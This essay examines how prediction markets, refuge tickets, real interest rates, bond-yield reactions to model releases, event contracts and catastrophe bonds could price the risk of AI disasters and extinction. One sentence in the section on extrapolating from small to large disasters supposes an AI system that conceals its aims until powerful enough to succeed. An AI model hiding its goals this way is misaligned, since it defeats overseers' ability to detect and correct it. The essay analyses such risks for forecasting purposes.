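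The price would also depend on interest rates, wealth and the local economy. Hanson's *Compare Refuge, Resort*, on Overcoming Bias, therefore pairs each refuge with a resort that is equally basic but offers little protection, and measures danger by how many resort tickets people will trade for one refuge ticket. Some tickets could also be valid only if a government adopts a certain policy, and others only if it does not. Comparing their prices would show which choice traders consider safer.

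For example, suppose a day at the resort is worth $50, the chance of a disaster on that day is one in 100,000, and the refuge raises its occupants' chance of survival by 50 percentage points. If a buyer values certain survival at $1 million, the protection is worth $5, so one refuge ticket trades for 1.1 resort tickets. But if the refuge gives no protection against the disaster, one refuge ticket trades for one resort ticket at any level of risk. An AI system able to cause extinction might also be able to reach people in a mine, so refuge tickets would be least informative about the worst AI disasters.

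Hanson estimates that a shelter to house 36 people for four years would cost $2 million, or just under $14,000 per person per year. He expects ticket sales to cover only part of this, so someone would have to subsidize the scheme to get the information and the protection. A commenter objected that people in power would seize the tickets in a crisis. Hanson replied that a substantial chance of admission is enough, and that broken promises would distort a comparison of two policies only if they were more likely under one than the other. His reply supports comparing policies, but ticket prices would still understate the overall danger, because buyers would pay less for tickets that might be confiscated.

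### Near misses and later opinions

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that traders who overestimate the risk of extinction gradually lose their money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. The market therefore corrects only overestimates. He suggests trading contracts on near misses instead, such as conventional wars between nuclear powers or accidents in biological laboratories. People survive these events and they recur, so traders lose money for both kinds of error.

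The price of a near miss is useful only with an estimate of how often near misses turn into disasters. If one in 100 does, a 10 percent chance of a near miss implies a 0.1 percent chance of disaster. If one in 1,000 does, the implied chance is 0.01 percent. Researchers can't estimate this ratio for extinction from the historical record, because nobody would survive to record a near miss that led to it. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* makes a similar point about asteroids, since people can observe only impact histories that left someone alive to study them.

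Polymarket has listed a contract that comes close to a bet on an AI near miss. On October 10, 2026, its price implied a 40 percent chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Such a contract settles quickly, and money keeps its value whatever the result. But a company might pause because of an accident, a new law or public pressure, so the price doesn't measure danger alone.

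Traders can also bet on what other people will believe later. *Bets on an Extreme Future* recommends betting on the odds that people will give when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. Someone who expects AI to look more dangerous each year could buy now and sell later to people who have come to agree. The blogger behind Strange Loop Canon initially thought that anyone who feared an AI catastrophe could make money this way. He concluded that the strategy fails for those who expect the catastrophe to come without warning, because other people would not have time to change their minds.

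### Interest rates

Bond prices may already contain some information about extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that both extreme outcomes of AI should raise real interest rates. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savings available, borrowers must offer higher rates. In a standard model, the real rate is roughly

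r = ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1, g is 2 percent and δ is zero, the rate is 3 percent. If growth rises to 30 percent a year, the three economists' benchmark for transformative AI, the rate rises to 31 percent.

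Unlike the buyer of an extinction contract, someone who expects rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as other investors agree. In the original version of the argument, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year rates that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), recorded in March, Halperin said the 30-year real rate of 2.75 percent was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms.

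By August 20 the rate at a US government auction had reached 2.973 percent, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The rise is not clear evidence about AI. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) reports big jumps after the US tariff announcement known as "Liberation Day" and after the war with Iran began. In the formula, one extra percentage point could mean a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction (26 percent over 30 years), but it could equally mean that people expect to get richer slightly faster.

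Interest rates could reveal a widespread belief that extinction is likely within a few decades, but not a belief that it has a few percent chance of happening this century. AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median chance of 3 percent that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the period, that risk adds about 0.04 percentage points to the real rate. Thirty-year yields briefly fell by more than twice as much, about 0.09 points, just before the August auction.

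### Bond yields when new models come out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US government bond yields moved around 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were statistically significant around the 17 releases when Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier, while yields changed little around the other 13.

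This is the opposite of what the simple argument predicts for good news about AI progress. If the standard model is right, each release lowered either investors' expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases the second figure adds up to 2.93 points, so investors' initial estimate would have to have been at least 2.9 percent. Andrews and Farboodi consider the figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

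They also checked whether a change in the chance of an extreme outcome could explain the results by itself. Extinction would make both an ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one worthless. If the two mature on the same day, a higher extinction risk lowers their prices by the same proportion and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Around the releases the ratio did change for long maturities, so something else must also have moved yields. The same reasoning implies that comparing two assets that pay on the same date can't measure extinction risk, because the risk cancels out.

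Other economists have explained how yields could fall even as AI speeds up growth. In a model by Maresca, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In the model, AI shifts wealth toward owners of risky assets, and the people who set the price of safe bonds may become poorer. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent.

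Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of default swaps on US debt, which is some evidence against this. Others dispute the link between growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing, and Andrews and Farboodi mention models in which growth brings new kinds of goods and rates need not rise.

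The fall in yields may also depend on which models researchers count. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of models that anyone can download, and that the effect of all releases combined was hard to distinguish from zero. These studies suggest that bond investors react to AI news, but economists disagree about whether a higher extinction risk would raise yields noticeably and about what a fall in yields means.

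### Disasters that leave markets standing

Most AI disasters that people could plausibly bet on would not end the world. An AI system might shut down a power grid, help someone release a pathogen or crash a banking network, and an exchange could still pay the winners. The value of k would be about 1 for an accident that kills 1,000 people in one country, since few traders would be affected, but it could be well below 1 if the disaster damaged payment systems or the exchange itself.

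The price could also be higher than the event's probability. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models AI stocks as protection against a sudden leap in AI that reduces investors' own consumption, so investors in the model accept a high price for them. (An AI system wrote all of the paper except the preface.) For the same reason, people would pay extra for an event contract that paid out when AI took their jobs.

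Settlement is harder than it looks. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths are enough, and requires that the AI's decisions, actions or outputs cause the harm directly. An early set of prices from its 70 traders gave these chances:

| Incident happens by the end of | Price |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% |
| 2026 | 34% |
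| 2027 | 45% |
| 2028 | 53% |
| 2029 | 55% |
| 2030 | 71% |

The traders added only 2 percentage points for 2029 but 16 for 2030, although nothing in the question makes 2030 eight times as dangerous. Careless pricing is a more likely explanation than a real difference in risk, and such errors would be much more serious in a contract that costs a few cents.

Another question, Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, excludes gradual effects such as worsening mental health unless an investigation attributes a specific number of deaths mainly to an AI system. But it counts deaths in self-driving cars cumulatively. If these cars killed 100 people a year for ten years, the question would settle YES without any single disaster, even if the cars were much safer than human drivers.

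### What a 6-cent price could mean

Suppose a real-money contract pays a dollar if an AI system causes at least 1,000 deaths in one event within two years. The contract costs 6 cents, and the exchange pays no interest. A trader who can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere has no reason to sell the contract for less than 7.5 cents, even if the event is impossible, because 1 − 1/1.04² is 0.075. The 6-cent price is therefore consistent with a probability of zero.

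It is also consistent with much higher probabilities. The price implies odds of 6 to 94. If k is 0.5, the true odds are twice as high, a chance of about 11 percent. The table shows the probability the same price implies under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Chance of the disaster |
|---|---|
| k is 1 and money earns 4% elsewhere | Anywhere from 0 to 6.5% |
| k is 3, no interest | 2.1% |
| k is 1, no interest, and the exchange wrongly settles 5% of disasters as NO and 1% of non-disasters as YES | 5.3% |
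| k is 0.5, no interest | 11% |
| k is 0.1, no interest | 39% |

Combining a k of 0.5 with the 4 percent return elsewhere gives a range from zero to about 12 percent. People who think AI disasters are a fantasy and people who think they are quite likely could both cite the price in support. All these figures also assume that traders agree about the probability and don't overpay for longshots, and neither assumption is likely to hold for a new kind of disaster.

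### Contract terms that would narrow the range

Paying interest would help most. If the exchange paid 3.5 percent a year on the money both sides put up, the lowest price at which selling a contract on an impossible event is worthwhile would fall from 7.5 cents to about 1 cent. With k at 1, a 6-cent price would then imply a chance between 5.0 and 6.1 percent.

Shorter contracts help less than they seem to, because the risk shrinks along with the limit. For a three-month contract without interest, the same limit is about 1 cent. But a risk that adds up to 6 percent over two years is only about 0.8 percent in three months, so the fair price would still be below the limit. Three-month contracts do give traders and researchers more results to learn from, since eight of them settle in the time it takes one two-year contract to settle.

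A sponsor could pay the interest on NO positions, which at 4 percent would cost $400,000 a year for $10 million of positions. The sponsor could also fund an automated market maker, which was more accurate than an order book in the intelligence agencies' forecasting tournament, particularly on questions with few traders. Without a subsidy, few people may trade. Kalshi's weekly contracts on COVID cases and vaccinations averaged only $8,000 each, and Asterisk found no sign that hospitals or disease agencies used the prices.

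Precise settlement terms would make a contract less likely to settle YES by mistake. A good contract on an AI disaster would require all the deaths to come from one event, name the body that counts them and set a date for the count. It would also state how directly the AI must have caused the harm, since investigators may take years to decide whether a software error or an operator was to blame.

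Exchanges could also list several contracts, each covering a separate band of disaster size, such as 1,000 to 10,000 deaths or more than 10,000. At most one of them can pay out, so one deposit can back a seller's positions on all of them. The 7.5-cent limit then applies to their combined price rather than to each price. With three equally priced bands, a contract on an impossible disaster could cost no more than about 2.5 cents.

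### From small disasters to large ones

A ladder might also help estimate the chance of disasters too large for any contract to cover. Suppose the chance of at least 1,000 deaths is 6 percent and the chance of at least 10,000 is 2 percent. If each further tenfold increase in deaths also divides the chance by three, the chance of at least a million deaths is 0.22 percent, and the chance of at least a billion is 0.008 percent.

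The estimate depends almost entirely on the second price. If that price were 1 cent instead of 2, each step would divide the chance by six. The estimate for a million deaths would be one-eighth as high, and the estimate for a billion would be 1/64 as high. On an exchange that trades only in whole cents, rounding alone could cause this difference.

The larger assumption is that big disasters are scaled-up versions of small ones. That may hold for earthquakes, but with AI, small accidents could overstate or understate the risk of large ones. Small accidents might lead governments to impose rules that prevent large ones. An AI system that concealed its aims until it was powerful enough to succeed might cause no small disasters, and the ladder would look reassuring until the catastrophe happened.

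Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, objects to yes-or-no contracts on disasters more generally. Such a contract pays the same amount whether 1,000 or 10 million people die. This matters because a few extreme cases account for most of the harm from wars, earthquakes and financial losses. It would matter little if most disasters above a threshold were close to it, as most people over two metres tall are close to two metres.

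In one distribution Taleb uses as an illustration, events above any threshold average about 7.7 times that threshold. If AI disasters followed it, half of those that killed at least 1,000 people would kill fewer than about 1,800, but the average death toll would be about 7,700. Because no size of disaster would be typical, even a perfectly accurate probability would be a poor guide to how much a government should spend. Taleb prefers insurance and options that pay in proportion to the damage. A ladder of contracts at rising damage thresholds is a compromise, since matching the harm exactly would take infinitely many contracts.

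Taleb also argues that people who seem to overestimate rare disasters may be accounting for how severe the disasters could be, and he lists Barberis among the researchers who overlook this. This is a reasonable defense of people who buy insurance, but not of people who overpay for event contracts, which pay the same amount however bad the disaster is.

### Paying people when disasters happen

During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, people bet more than $1.2 million on Polymarket on how the fires would spread, how long they would last and what the political consequences would be. Aeon's *What is the real cost of betting on weather catastrophes?* quotes a user who joked that the volume was high enough to cause another fire. The worry that someone might cause a disaster to win a bet is more serious when contracts are cheap. A bettor who bought 100,000 YES shares at 6 cents and then caused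 the disaster would turn $6,000 into $100,000.

Thin trading limits the profit from sabotage, since few sellers would offer that many shares at 6 cents. A subsidy that made the price more accurate would also increase that profit. An employee who knew that a laboratory's safeguards were failing could profit by buying YES and staying silent. NO holders would have an incentive to prevent a disaster, or to hide one until the contract expired. US law lets regulators block contracts on terrorism and war, but it does not name industrial or software accidents.

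Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign* is designed to avoid rewarding disaster. If humanity survives to 2100, a panel of experts will estimate how likely it had been to survive from the start of 2024, and traders will be paid according to that estimate, so nobody profits from extinction. But the payment is more than 70 years away, and the experts will know that humanity survived, which may make them underestimate the danger. Only three people had traded on the question.

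### Forecasts from people who had nothing to collect

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked for the chance of AI disasters directly. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

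The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the most accurate participants, so it rewarded participants partly for predicting what other groups would forecast. This avoids the problem of k, but it rewards agreement with other forecasters, who may all be wrong.

An ordinary contract could not settle the disagreement between the two groups. If the risk is the same every year, the superforecasters' estimate implies a fair price of 0.06 cents for a two-year contract on an AI catastrophe, and the experts' estimate implies 0.33 cents. Both prices are below the one-cent minimum on many contracts and far below 7.5 cents, the price at which selling a contract on an impossible event becomes worthwhile if the seller earns no interest.

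Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk, to about 1 percent, when asked to assume that AI as capable as people, or as transformative as the industrial revolution, would arrive by 2070. Both groups underestimated AI progress, so forecasts that depended on slow progress were probably too low even by the forecasters' own reasoning.

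Wording also greatly affects such small estimates. When the researchers surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent with one question format and one in 15 million with another that used odds and examples of rare events. The experts' background material listed earlier estimates of AI risk, several of them 5 percent, which may have influenced their answers too.

### Insurance and bonds for AI disasters

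Strange Loop Canon proposes that a bank could create a note that pays if AI causes a collapse, or a "doom swap" whose buyer pays premiums until a defined event triggers a payout. Different groups of investors could cover misuse of AI, biological disasters and the collapse of society, each accepting a different level of risk. A swap's buyer would receive the payout only if the seller could still pay, and a bank that had sold many swaps might fail in the disaster they covered.

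A catastrophe bond would avoid that problem, because investors hand over their money at the start. They also earn interest on it, which would remove the main reason a contract can trade at 6 cents even if the risk is zero. If investors charged two to five times the expected loss, as insurance against rare disasters often costs, a premium of 6 percent a year would imply an expected loss of 1.2 to 3 percent a year.

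Investors in hurricane bonds can check their models against decades of storms, but a modeler for an AI catastrophe bond would have almost no comparable record. Investors might therefore demand a much larger margin, and nobody could tell how much of the premium came from the danger itself rather than from uncertainty about it.
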